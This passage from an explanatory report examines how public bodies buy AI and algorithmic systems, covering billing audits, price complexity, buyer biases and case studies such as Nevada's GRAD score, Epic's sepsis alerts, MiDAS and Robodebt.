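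Other designs would change the provider's own systems. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a prototype for services in which an intermediary chooses among providers. The intermediary and the provider both sign a record of each request, and an auditor matches every accepted request with exactly one receipt before recalculating the total. This catches a bill that includes one genuine receipt twice and leaves out another. TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request and had little effect on how much work the servers could handle.

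Those speeds are for signed receipts. A signature proves who reported a count but doesn't prove that the count is right, so TokenProv can also use secure hardware or a mathematical proof that the provider produces later. Secure hardware runs the model in a sealed part of the processor and certifies which model it ran. When Cai and colleagues tried it with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by less than 3%. But customers can't install any of this themselves. The provider has to agree to it, and has little reason to if its customers never ask.

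### Prices that are hard to compare

Vendors can also profit from complicated price lists. *Strategic Price Complexity in Retail Financial Markets* (Carlin, 2009) models firms that sell an identical product and choose a price and how complicated to make it. Customers who understand the prices buy the cheapest offer, and the rest choose at random. The more complicated the prices, the fewer customers understand them.

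Suppose four vendors sell the same service to ten agencies. Supplying each agency costs 100, and the most expensive vendor charges 150. Agencies that can compare prices choose the cheapest vendor, and the rest choose at random. If eight agencies can compare prices, the most expensive vendor makes half a sale on average, for an average profit of 25. If complicated prices leave only four able to compare, it averages one and a half sales and a profit of 75. The cheapest vendor prefers clear prices because it wins every agency that can compare them.

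In Carlin's model, more competition tends to make prices more complicated. With more rivals, each firm is less likely to offer the lowest price, so it depends more on customers who can't tell which firm is cheapest. Inviting more bidders may therefore not help an agency that can't compare the bids it already has.

AI bids are often difficult to compare because vendors charge in different units. If one charges per user, another per token and a third per case plus a set-up fee, which is cheapest depends on how much staff will use the system. But a public buyer can ask all three to price the same workload for a year, for example 100,000 letters, 40 users and one change in the law. The workload estimate needs to be realistic, since one that is too low will favour the bid that charges per token.

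An agency might also have AI compare the bids. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) studied AI buyers in a simulation with two artificial sellers of a subscription service. Each seller chose one of three markups and one of three ways to describe its fees, some of which required the buyer to convert units. The AI buyer then chose an offer or bought nothing. It made the best choice 84% of the time with a calculator, but only 69% of the time when it received the correct total for each offer instead of a calculator.

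The ranking reversed once Ning let the sellers' choices depend on how the buyer behaved. In the worst case for consumers, the buyer with the correct totals came out 53 units ahead and the buyer with the calculator only 33. The calculator led to fewer mistakes, but sellers could make more money from the remaining ones. The result is artificial and fragile. When Ning recalculated it with resampled scenarios, the advantage of showing totals ranged from −13 to 34 units. Still, it gives an agency a reason to test an AI bid-reader on the kinds of offer where a misreading would benefit vendors most.

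## Why do buyers choose what looks sophisticated?

A vendor can profit from an opaque system if buyers consistently overrate it. Buyers might do so because they take complexity as a sign of quality. One experiment found a modest tendency to do this, mostly among people without technical training. The evidence on public buyers is more limited and suggests other causes, mainly pressure to buy AI and a shortage of staff who can check vendors' claims.

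### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to read short summaries of two published papers and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among Torres Strait islanders, and the other was about how a prison record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times to one of the two summaries, chosen at random. The sentence introduced a mathematical model with an equation that made no sense in either context.

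| Field of degree | Participants | Extra points for the summary with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 |

The equation clearly raised ratings in the humanities and "other" groups. It made no real difference to ratings from people with technical degrees, and the medical group was too small to tell. Experience of reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation and give it the benefit of the doubt, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. Eriksson also cites a similar study in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological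 explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

A slightly higher quality rating can offset a higher price in a tender. Suppose quality counts for 60 marks and price for 40, and each bid's price mark is 40 times the lowest price divided by the bid's own price. If an irrelevant equation raised a bid's quality rating by 6.6 points out of 100, the bid would gain about four marks, enough to make up for a price 11% above the lowest. The effect in a real tender may well be smaller, because Eriksson's participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work and had no reason to read closely.

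### Features that look good in a demonstration

Buyers may also choose complexity because they misjudge what they will want later. *Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) found that consumers care more about a product's capabilities, and less about its ease of use, before using it than after. They therefore tend to choose products with too many features and are less satisfied than they would have been with something simpler.

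In the researchers' model, the number of features that attracts the most first-time buyers is higher than the number that makes a customer most valuable over time, because annoyed customers don't come back. A firm that depends on future sales should therefore offer fewer features. Lock-in weakens this incentive. If leaving would cost a benefits office $60,000, it may renew a product that its caseworkers find tiresome, so the vendor can design the product to impress at the demonstration and worry less about daily use. In a public body, the people who watch the demonstration may not be the ones who use the product.

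Rust advised consumers to try several products before buying, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2006). City staff can't always do that before signing a contract.

These findings concern how many features a product has, not how complex its model is. A vendor can put a ten-line formula behind thirty dashboards, or a large neural network behind a single button. Feature fatigue helps explain why an office might buy the product with more dashboards, but not why it would prefer one that runs on a neural network.

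### How much is an explanation worth?

When asked directly, most people say they want AI they can understand. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Representative samples in the US and Britain rated the importance of understanding an AI system at about 3.7 out of 5, averaged over a range of uses. People cared more when the stakes were high or when the system was rationing something scarce, such as vaccines. In an earlier study in the series, participants rated understanding as most important for parole decisions and least important for organising photographs.

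Participants gave up some of this understanding in exchange for accuracy. In two further studies, they moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they mildly preferred accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. The preference was stronger when the stakes were high, but only very slightly in the larger study. Nussberger and colleagues also warn that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive.

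A system that makes predictions from ordinary records about people can often be made easier to understand without becoming less accurate. A buyer who believes that the opaque product must be more accurate will accept the opacity and may gain no accuracy from it. Correcting that belief might change more purchases than persuading buyers to value explanations.

Preferences also depend on what the system is for. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each of 18 people who deliberated for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanations at least as much. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) found a similar split in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, in which 468 online participants chose a system on behalf of an organisation.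 Participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Describing performance as an error rate instead of an accuracy rate didn't change their choices, but it did affect how trustworthy they found the system.

People may say they value explanations but be unwilling to pay for them, so some researchers include prices in their studies. In a choice-based conjoint study, participants choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, and the researchers work out from the choices how much each feature is worth to them. *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2021) used this method to study preferences for personal AI assistants among more than 1,000 people in Germany. The participants valued explanations, but a small extra cost was enough to cancel that value. König and colleagues concluded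 that consumer demand was unlikely to bring about explainable AI and that regulation was needed.

The result was more favourable in Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024), which reports that transparency had the largest effect on which assistant 833 adults chose, ahead of performance, energy use and monthly cost. The lead researcher nevertheless described cost as a strong factor and transparency as a secondary concern for many consumers. The two studies may differ less than they seem to, because in this kind of experiment a feature looks more important when the options vary more widely in it. The ranking therefore depends partly on which prices and levels of transparency the researchers included.

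A public body may have even less reason to pay for explanations than these consumers did. Someone who buys a personal assistant receives its explanations, but when a benefits office buys a readable score, much of the gain goes to claimants who can challenge a mistake. The office bears the cost and has to handle the challenges.

### From shoppers to purchasing teams

The people in these experiments were mostly choosing for themselves or answering hypothetical questions. A purchasing team has written criteria, several reviewers and more time, which should make it harder to impress. But having several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If ten people without statistical training all assume that an irrelevant equation is meaningful, averaging their scores won't remove the error. Adding one statistician to the panel could do more to correct it than adding ten more generalists.

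Direct evidence on public buyers comes mostly from interviews. In *Spending wisely*, Machirori and Studman (2024) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research organisation, studied how local government in England buys AI. They interviewed 29 experts from 19 organisations, including people who bought, supplied and regulated the technology, and then held a workshop with 17 participants.

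Interviewees said some councils were buying AI because they felt pressure to innovate, save money and not be left behind. In some cases the council's existing computer systems weren't ready for it. Like US city staff, procurers often couldn't interpret suppliers' technical information, and concerns about intellectual property hindered their attempts to find out how a model worked. Some data governance specialists complained that colleagues consulted them only after making the decision.

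This leaves councils relying on vendors for expertise as well as for products. Few councils know how to evaluate an AI system once it is running, so they let suppliers "mark their own homework", in the report's phrase. Councils also share little information with one another, and the interviewees said vendors sometimes exploit this by exaggerating how widely used and successful a product is. A council that fears falling behind is especially open to such claims, though it could ask for the names of other customers and ring them to check.

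Machirori and Studman describe their research as small. They don't say how many councils buy under pressure, and their interviewees weren't a representative sample of buyers. There is also contrary evidence that many councils fear a failed innovation because they can't learn from one another's results, which makes them less willing to take risks with AI. And a council that buys AI to look modern may end up with an opaque system because it never compared the product with a checklist, not because it wanted opacity.

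### Why "AI" becomes the requirement

Tight budgets are one source of the pressure. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) notes that some English local government budgets have halved since 2010. In a survey it cites, almost one in five councils thought they would probably declare effective bankruptcy that year or the next. One think tank argued that tools such as ChatGPT could save public services billions of pounds. A council under this pressure has good reason to look for such savings, but less money to check whether they are real.

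Targets that count AI tools can make this problem worse. Suppose a department has to report how many it has introduced. If it replaces the 200-field score with a points table that finds just as many errors, its total falls by one and it appears to be doing worse. The two products would score the same under a target for errors found per 500 rechecks.

A tender that asks for "an AI system" also excludes the points table, even if the staff who wrote it had no particular preference for complexity. The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy on these purchases and found no clear, shared definition of AI. It also counted more than 50 terms for ideas related to social benefit, including 14 for fairness and eight for transparency. Staff following those documents could reasonably disagree about whether a points table counts as AI, or what a vendor must disclose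 to be transparent. It is unclear how often targets or loose wording decide a purchase.

### Someone else to blame

An official who makes unpopular decisions may find an opaque system useful because the official can blame it for them. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering. Somebody with power over a decision hands part of it to a system, presents the system as accurate or neutral, and so avoids answering for the result. Officials have this opportunity wherever an outside score helps divide public money, as in Nevada's school funding.

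Nussberger and colleagues mention a Covid-19 vaccination plan that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was actually a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Their excuse depended on outsiders not having seen the formula, so a published points table would have made that excuse much harder to use.

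*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that people also avoid explanations that might embarrass them. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. They could look at an AI's prediction of default risk and, separately, at an explanation of it. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents and others got $1 if the borrower repaid, according to Altiorem's summary of the paper. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction, but they were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details.

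The reluctance was only partly strategic. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have helped them predict better. They were willing to pay about a quarter less for an explanation after receiving private information that made it more useful to them. A brief tutorial raised the amount by almost as much. Some buyers may therefore neglect explanations because nobody has shown them how to use them, and that is easier to fix than a wish to avoid blame.

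Deliberate ignorance can also backfire. In Chan's study, other participants could fine loan officers who had accepted biased recommendations. Altiorem reports that the fines were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out about the bias. The participants knew the officers had made that choice, but the public seldom learns whether an agency asked its vendor for an explanation. Publishing the questions an agency put to bidders could make ignorance a weaker excuse.

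This is still thin evidence that officials buy opaque systems to escape blame. In the vaccine case, officials used the excuse after something went wrong, and nothing suggests they chose the formula for that purpose. Hunsicker and colleagues asked some participants to be ready to justify their choice of system and told others they wouldn't need to. This made no difference to whether participants preferred accuracy or transparency.

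### Scanners for schools

Buyers can also overrate a product because its seller has misled them. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business claims, brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells weapons scanners. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 schools in 40 states had its Express scanners. Evolv marketed Express as a high-tech, AI-powered alternative to metal detectors. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70%.

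According to the FTC's complaint against Evolv, one of the company's scanners missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022 that somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. At a school where 1,000 students arrive each morning without weapons, that would mean about 500 needless stops. Evolv later introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some and might require more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so students could hand over harmless items first. The FTC argued that this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

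A cautious school might have asked for an independent test, and Evolv told customers that a "fully independent third party" had validated its product. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped the testing centre design the experiment and worked with it to remove negative findings from the report. Buyers therefore need to know who designed a test and who could edit the results, as well as who carried it out.

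The settlement banned Evolv from misrepresenting its products and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but it didn't give them their money back. Ferguson explains that the FTC was using a legal power that allows only orders about future conduct, and thought even the right to cancel was at the very limit of that power. Holyoak (2024), another commissioner, supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reports that Evolv denied wrongdoing.

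Many customers stayed with Evolv after the FTC action. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* says that schools and other venues, including Disney and football stadiums, reported high satisfaction and successful detections. In the same article, NYU professor Rachel Greenstadt called the gains real but saw "a big gap between the promises and the reality". KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that some Utah schools had problems with the scanners, while others valued them as a deterrent.

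These customers may be right that the scanners are worth having, since they shorten queues and seeing one may discourage people from bringing weapons. But the customers' satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because a school usually never learns about the weapons a scanner misses. Staff could measure both missed weapons and false alarms by walking through with test knives and ordinary school bags, at the sensitivity setting the school uses.

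### An algorithm that wasn't there

The FTC's case against Evolv followed five others it had announced earlier that autumn under the name Operation AI Comply. A more recent case involved Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, whose product allegedly did not contain the advertised technology. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the three firms to pay a total of $930,000. Cox's share was $880,000, according to Quartz (2026).

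The firms sold small businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening". They said a proprietary algorithm picked up conversations through people's smart devices and used them to target local advertisements. According to the National Law Review, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and didn't accurately place the advertisements in the areas customers had chosen. Customers couldn't easily check whether the service used voice data, because an advertisement looks the same whatever data is used to target it. They could have checked the locations by asking for a record of where the advertisements had appeared.

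Such enforcement has limited reach. The FTC acted only after Evolv's scanners were in hundreds of schools and Active Listening had paying customers. The law against deception also does little about a vendor that truthfully calls a mediocre product "AI-powered" and lets buyers assume the AI makes it better, so purchasing teams have to test that assumption themselves.

### Distrust, and good reasons to choose complexity

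Complexity can also put buyers off. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found an AI system that recommended jokes opaque, so they avoided relying on it even though they knew it performed better than humans. They also mention doctors who rejected AI systems because they couldn't see how the systems worked. A vendor with buyers like these would gain from making its product easier to understand.

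Other buyers choose a complex product because it works better. A hospital that picked eCART over a public points table would have had good evidence for its choice. An outsider who knew only that the hospital had bought proprietary AI couldn't tell whether it wanted better performance or wanted to look modern. The hospital's records would show whether anyone had compared the product with the free alternative before buying it.

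A procurement team can run a similar check on itself. It could score each bid first on its test results alone, with the vendors' names and methods hidden, and again after the presentations. If the complex product leads both times, the team has a sound reason to consider paying more for it. If it leads only after the presentations, the team should ask whether it learned about something the tests had missed, such as better support or an easier screen for caseworkers, or was just impressed by a slide full of equations.

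## What happened when public bodies bought opaque systems?

Public bodies have wasted money and harmed people with opaque systems, but opacity was often only part of the cause. Nevada's school-funding score is secret, but the rule that excluded most pupils is in a public law. Two of the most damaging systems, in Michigan and Australia, relied on fairly simple rules.

Failures also get far more attention than successes. Houston's teacher scores and Idaho's care budgets became well known because people sued, and a claims score that works rarely leads to a lawsuit. The known cases illustrate how purchases can go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

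### Nevada's at-risk pupils

Nevada gives school districts extra money for pupils who are likely to struggle. It used to identify them by their eligibility for free or reduced-price school meals, which depends on family income. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) describes how the state's 2023 education budget replaced that measure with a machine-learning score from Infinite Campus, whose software manages pupil records. The GRAD (Graduation Related Analytic Data) score runs from 50 to 150, and a low score means a pupil is unlikely to graduate on time. Nevada is the only state that uses it to distribute funding, according to The Nevada Independent.

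The meals count was simple, but it no longer separated needy pupils from the rest. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, an evaluation for the state by the research organisation WestEd (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), reports that 82% of Nevada's pupils qualified by 2023/24. Education Week (2024) reports that the count had become "increasingly unreliable". Direct certification was a better simple alternative, covering the 42% of pupils whose families already took part in certain assistance programmes.

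Infinite Campus disclosed what kinds of data go into the score but not how it combines them. Slides from the Nevada Department of Education mention 75 data points, covering grades, attendance, behaviour and "stability", which includes a pupil's zip code and time in foster care. Schools can't see how much each factor counts, Carson Now reports. In other slides, the department acknowledges that the method "lacks transparency", but credits it with real-time data. A state lawmaker has questioned why Nevada uses it, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*.

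The new score concentrated the money on far fewer pupils:

| | Meals count, fiscal year 2022 | GRAD score, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils funded | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Extra money per pupil | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3m | $198.7m |

The state's total spending on these pupils more than tripled. If the state had spread the 2024 total across everyone in the 2022 count, the money would have come to about $800 per pupil. That might pay for very little, so there was a real case for choosing a smaller group.

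It is harder to say whether the score identified the right pupils. Tanner and colleagues found that 60% of the pupils it selected were at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of other pupils, and that 74% qualified through direct certification. They take some reassurance from this overlap with other measures of need, but much of it is built in, because test results, foster care and eligibility for free meals are all inputs to the score. They say their case for the score's precision depends on "assuming" that the algorithm is accurate. Unlike researchers in Wisconsin, they didn't check how many low-scoring pupils later failed to graduate, which is the outcome the score predicts.

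The evaluation does show how unstable the score is. Tanner and colleagues compared the pupils who qualified in 2022/23 with those who qualified a year later, and worked out what would have happened under direct certification:

| Change, as a share of the first year's pupils | GRAD score | Direct certification |
|---|---|---|
| Lost funding because their score or certification changed | 27% | 12% |
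| Gained funding because their score or certification changed | 30% | 9% |
| Net change in the number funded, from all causes | −3.6% | −4.0% |

The statewide total hardly moved, but some districts' counts of at-risk pupils fell sharply. Washoe County's fell by 1,833, or 36%, compared with 7% under direct certification. At the 2025 rate of $3,294 per pupil, that is about $6m. The count barely changed that year in Clark County, which has most of the state's at-risk pupils. The county later lost $36m in a single year, according to *HOPE FOR SYSTEMIC SUPPORT FOR AT-RISK STUDENTS REDUCED TO TRIAGE*, a May 2026 article by Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group that opposes the score.

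Educate Nevada Now argues that the system punishes success, because pupils who improve with extra help lose the money that paid for it. That may be true of some of the 16,984 pupils who dropped out of the group because of their scores. Others may have lost funding without improving, because the cut-off is relative and enough other pupils fell below them. Some may have had a better week when the state read their scores, which it does once a year, on or around 1 October. The company's founder told Education Week (2024) that the score can change daily. A district that can't see the formula will struggle to tell which explanation applies. Under direct certification, it would know that a family had left an assistance programme.

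However, the small number of pupils is mainly a policy choice. A 2023 law limits the money to the fifth of pupils most in need, and pupils who are also learning English or receiving special education get their extra money from other funds. An open points table with the same limit would have funded roughly as many pupils. In testimony, Educate Nevada Now (2024) claimed that officials had chosen the number first and worked backwards, and that the adjustable cut-off had been "a selling point". If so, the vendor gave officials a convenient way to set the budget and pick pupils using a technical-looking score, but they could also have put the cut-off anywhere they wanted in a published ranking.

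Nevada has moved slowly since then. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) records that the commission voted in March 2024 to remove the one-fifth limit from the law and let the state's education board set the number every two years. The limit was still in force in May 2026, when removing it was one of four topics under consideration for the single bill the commission could propose. According to the commission's October 2025 minutes, an education board subcommittee had begun to review alternatives to the score, including direct certification and homelessness. The commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) shows that its at-risk working group was still waiting in April 2026 for data on what the money had achieved.

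The secret score may be easier to remove than the limit. The law quoted by The Nevada Independent lets the board choose "one or more measures" of need, so the board could drop Infinite Campus's score without waiting for the legislature. Switching to direct certification would mean spending more in total or less on each pupil. Educate Nevada Now expects 90,000 to 100,000 pupils to qualify, while November 2025 minutes of the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) give a figure of about 140,000 directly certified pupils. Dividing the 2024 total among 140,000 pupils would give each about $1,400, less than half the amount under the GRAD score.

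### Adjusting a score from outside

A buyer that can't change a vendor's model can still adjust the scores it produces. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for the early warning systems colleges use to find students who may not finish their courses. It studied a public college in Ontario that had bought a platform for building prediction models automatically. Staff could add new data but couldn't change the algorithm the platform selected, and they saw little of how it prepared the data.

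The researchers couldn't experiment on the college's own system, so they built one of the same general type using 168,550 student records and treated it as if a vendor controlled it. They tried six published methods for making scores fairer to different groups of students, none of which needs access to the model. The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities.

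Correcting a system to make it look fair can make it worse. Suppose 40 of every 100 domestic students and 20 of every 100 international students will fail to finish. A perfect system would flag exactly those students, but a dashboard that treats equal flag rates as fair would show a problem because domestic students are flagged twice as often. If the college adjusts the scores to flag 30 in each group, the dashboard will show a fair system, but advisers will miss 10 domestic students who need help and spend time on 10 international students who don't. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result "fairness theatre".

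Two of the six methods favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' own versions of those methods assumed that smaller groups were disadvantaged. At this college, international students were the smaller group, but the model consistently predicted that they were the most likely to succeed. An institution that can't examine the model may not notice such a mistake.

The study is better evidence about the buyer's position than about vendors. The replica may differ from the real product, and the researchers had no data on how the real one distributes its scores. They also didn't test what the college could have achieved with full access. Access would let the college change the data, the definition of success or the model, instead of only moving students on and off a list. It wouldn't remove the conflict between equal flag rates and accurate flags, which affects open models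 too. The study doesn't estimate costs, but each wrongly flagged student takes up an adviser's time.

### Two child-welfare scores

Child-welfare agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate thoroughly, and they make serious mistakes in both directions. Illinois bought a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback from Eckerd Connects, a non-profit organisation in Florida, and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. It was meant to pick out the children most likely to die or suffer serious injury. The state's investigators already used a structured safety checklist, which would have been a natural benchmark. Eckerd and Mindshare kept the model proprietary, as Hurley (2018) reports in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*

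The Chicago Tribune article *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says* (Jackson and Marx, 2017) reported that the tool gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90% probability of death or serious injury within two years. For 369 of them, the probability was 100%. But several children died in cases where the tool had given little warning. The agency's director ended the programme, which had cost $366,000, and an Eckerd spokesman admitted that the wording of the alerts was confusing.

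A vendor that sells a secret score has some reason to make it sound more certain than it is. But Illinois could have discovered the problem without the formula, by running the tool on a few thousand closed cases and counting how many of the children with scores above 90% had come to serious harm. The agency's previous director had awarded several contracts, including this one, without competition, which removed an obvious opportunity to ask for that test. The Tribune also reported errors in the state's own case records, which would have weakened any model.

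Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, instead invited competing proposals, chose a team of academics and owns the resulting tool. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given call screeners a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether to investigate a report about a child's welfare. The simpler alternative was for screeners to decide without a score, using the family records they could already look up. The county has published the tool's inputs and methods, commissioned an ethical review and let outside researchers study the records. The score is essentially a weighted sum of the inputs, but there are too many for a screener to check by hand.

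Its results have been modest. In an evaluation for the county, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) found that screeners became somewhat better at identifying children who needed further help, though part of the improvement faded. Racial disparities in case openings also narrowed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

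Eubanks (2018) argues in *Automating Inequality* that the tool mistakes poverty for danger, because families who depend on public services leave more records than families who pay for private help. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and that screeners' actual decisions reduced the gap to nine points. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against disabled parents.

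Publishing Allegheny's tool let critics name the inputs they objected to and gave researchers the records they needed to measure the gap, but it didn't make the tool fair. Allegheny also had to pay for research and reviews that Illinois skipped. The comparison can't isolate the effect of openness, because the tools did different jobs and Allegheny had unusually good data and an agency willing to study itself.

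### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection, can kill within hours, so hospitals want to detect it early. Epic, which sells electronic health records, includes a sepsis score in its software. Hospitals could instead use public checklists based on a few measurements, such as breathing rate and blood pressure. Epic's sepsis score is separate from its deterioration index, which did worse than a free points table in the comparison of hospital scores.

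Epic's documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic said customers could see the formula on their own systems, though outsiders couldn't. The model wasn't especially complex. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a form of logistic regression, the same general technique that matched COMPAS using two facts about each defendant.

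Wong and colleagues tested the score on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Hospitals were already using the score widely, and few had published a comparable test of it. The study didn't compare the score with the simple checklists, so it can't show that the checklists would have done better.

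A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggests why the score can look more accurate than it is. The score's AUROC was 0.87 when the study counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when it counted only those made before the patient met the definition of sepsis. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered tests or antibiotics partly reflects what the doctor already suspects. A hospital that wants early warning should therefore specify in its test when the prediction must arrive.

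Microsoft gave government customers free security upgrades, whereas Epic offered some hospitals money. Ross (2021) reported in STAT that Epic's incentive programme could be worth up to $1m to a health system, and that using its predictive algorithms was one way to qualify. The programme also rewarded other things, so the $1m wasn't a payment for the sepsis score alone, but it gave hospitals a reason to switch on an algorithm whether or not it helped patients. Of all these cases, this is the clearest evidence of a vendor's incentive working against careful testing. Hospitals lose nurses' and doctors' time to false alarms, and risk staff starting to ignore the real ones.

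Some of the evidence is positive. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed Epic's score to emergency doctors and pharmacists for some patients but not others. Patients whose scores were shown typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital. A score that ranks patients only moderately well can apparently still be useful when a pharmacist is ready to act on it. Epic later revised the model. STAT reported in 2022 that the new version relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and that Epic recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. The Michigan figures are therefore a poor guide to the newer version, and each hospital that follows the recommendation has a different model to test.

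### Simple rules that did great harm

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to catch people who claimed benefits while earning money. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and could accuse people of fraud without human review. Previously, an employee had looked into each discrepancy. Three companies worked on the system, which cost about $47m, according to *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018).

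MiDAS's main rules were crude. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks on benefits. MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply within 10 days, it could treat the silence as evidence of fraud. The notices included little explanation of the accusation.

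The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically between 2013 and 2015 and found that 85% were wrong. It had demanded that people repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and had seized some people's wages and tax refunds. Michigan repaid about $21m and agreed to a further $20m settlement in 2022.

Vendors built MiDAS, but the state made the worst decisions. It set the penalty, let the system act without review and cut staff who might have caught the errors. The damage didn't require a neural network, and a readable one-page summary of the rules would have alarmed any employment lawyer. Secrecy contributed in that the people accused couldn't see the averaging that produced the accusation.

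Secrecy explains even less in Australia, where the government ran its own scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Before 2015, staff who found a mismatch between a person's declared income and their tax record would usually ask the employer for details. Robodebt largely replaced that work with a division:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

A person who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then received benefits for the other half earned A$26,000 that year. The formula averaged this to A$1,000 a fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden A$1,000 each time they claimed benefits. They then had to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

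Journalists and welfare advocates had worked out the flaw in the Robodebt formula by early 2017, but the government kept using it until November 2019. Lawyers in one department had warned in 2014 that the approach would need a change in the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard evidence linking it to suicides. A 2021 settlement, worth about A$1.8bn, included refunds, cancelled debts and A$112m in compensation. The government agreed to pay another A$475m in 2025.

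An auditable system protects people only if someone is required to act on the audit. No vendor profited from hiding this formula, and being able to read it helped people explain what was wrong. But for almost three years, nobody who understood the flaw had the power to stop the scheme.

### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam wanted to find welfare applications that contained errors or fraud while investigating fewer honest applicants. Caseworkers already chose which applications to examine, so a new system had to do better than they did. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city developed Smart Check as an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate, visible contribution from each input. The model used 15 facts about an applicant and left out nationality, gender and age.

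The city was unusually open about the work. It hired outside experts to look for bias and gave the journalists access to the model and its test results. It also consulted welfare recipients, many of whom opposed the project. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers changed how much weight each past case had in the training data, and the bias shrank in tests.

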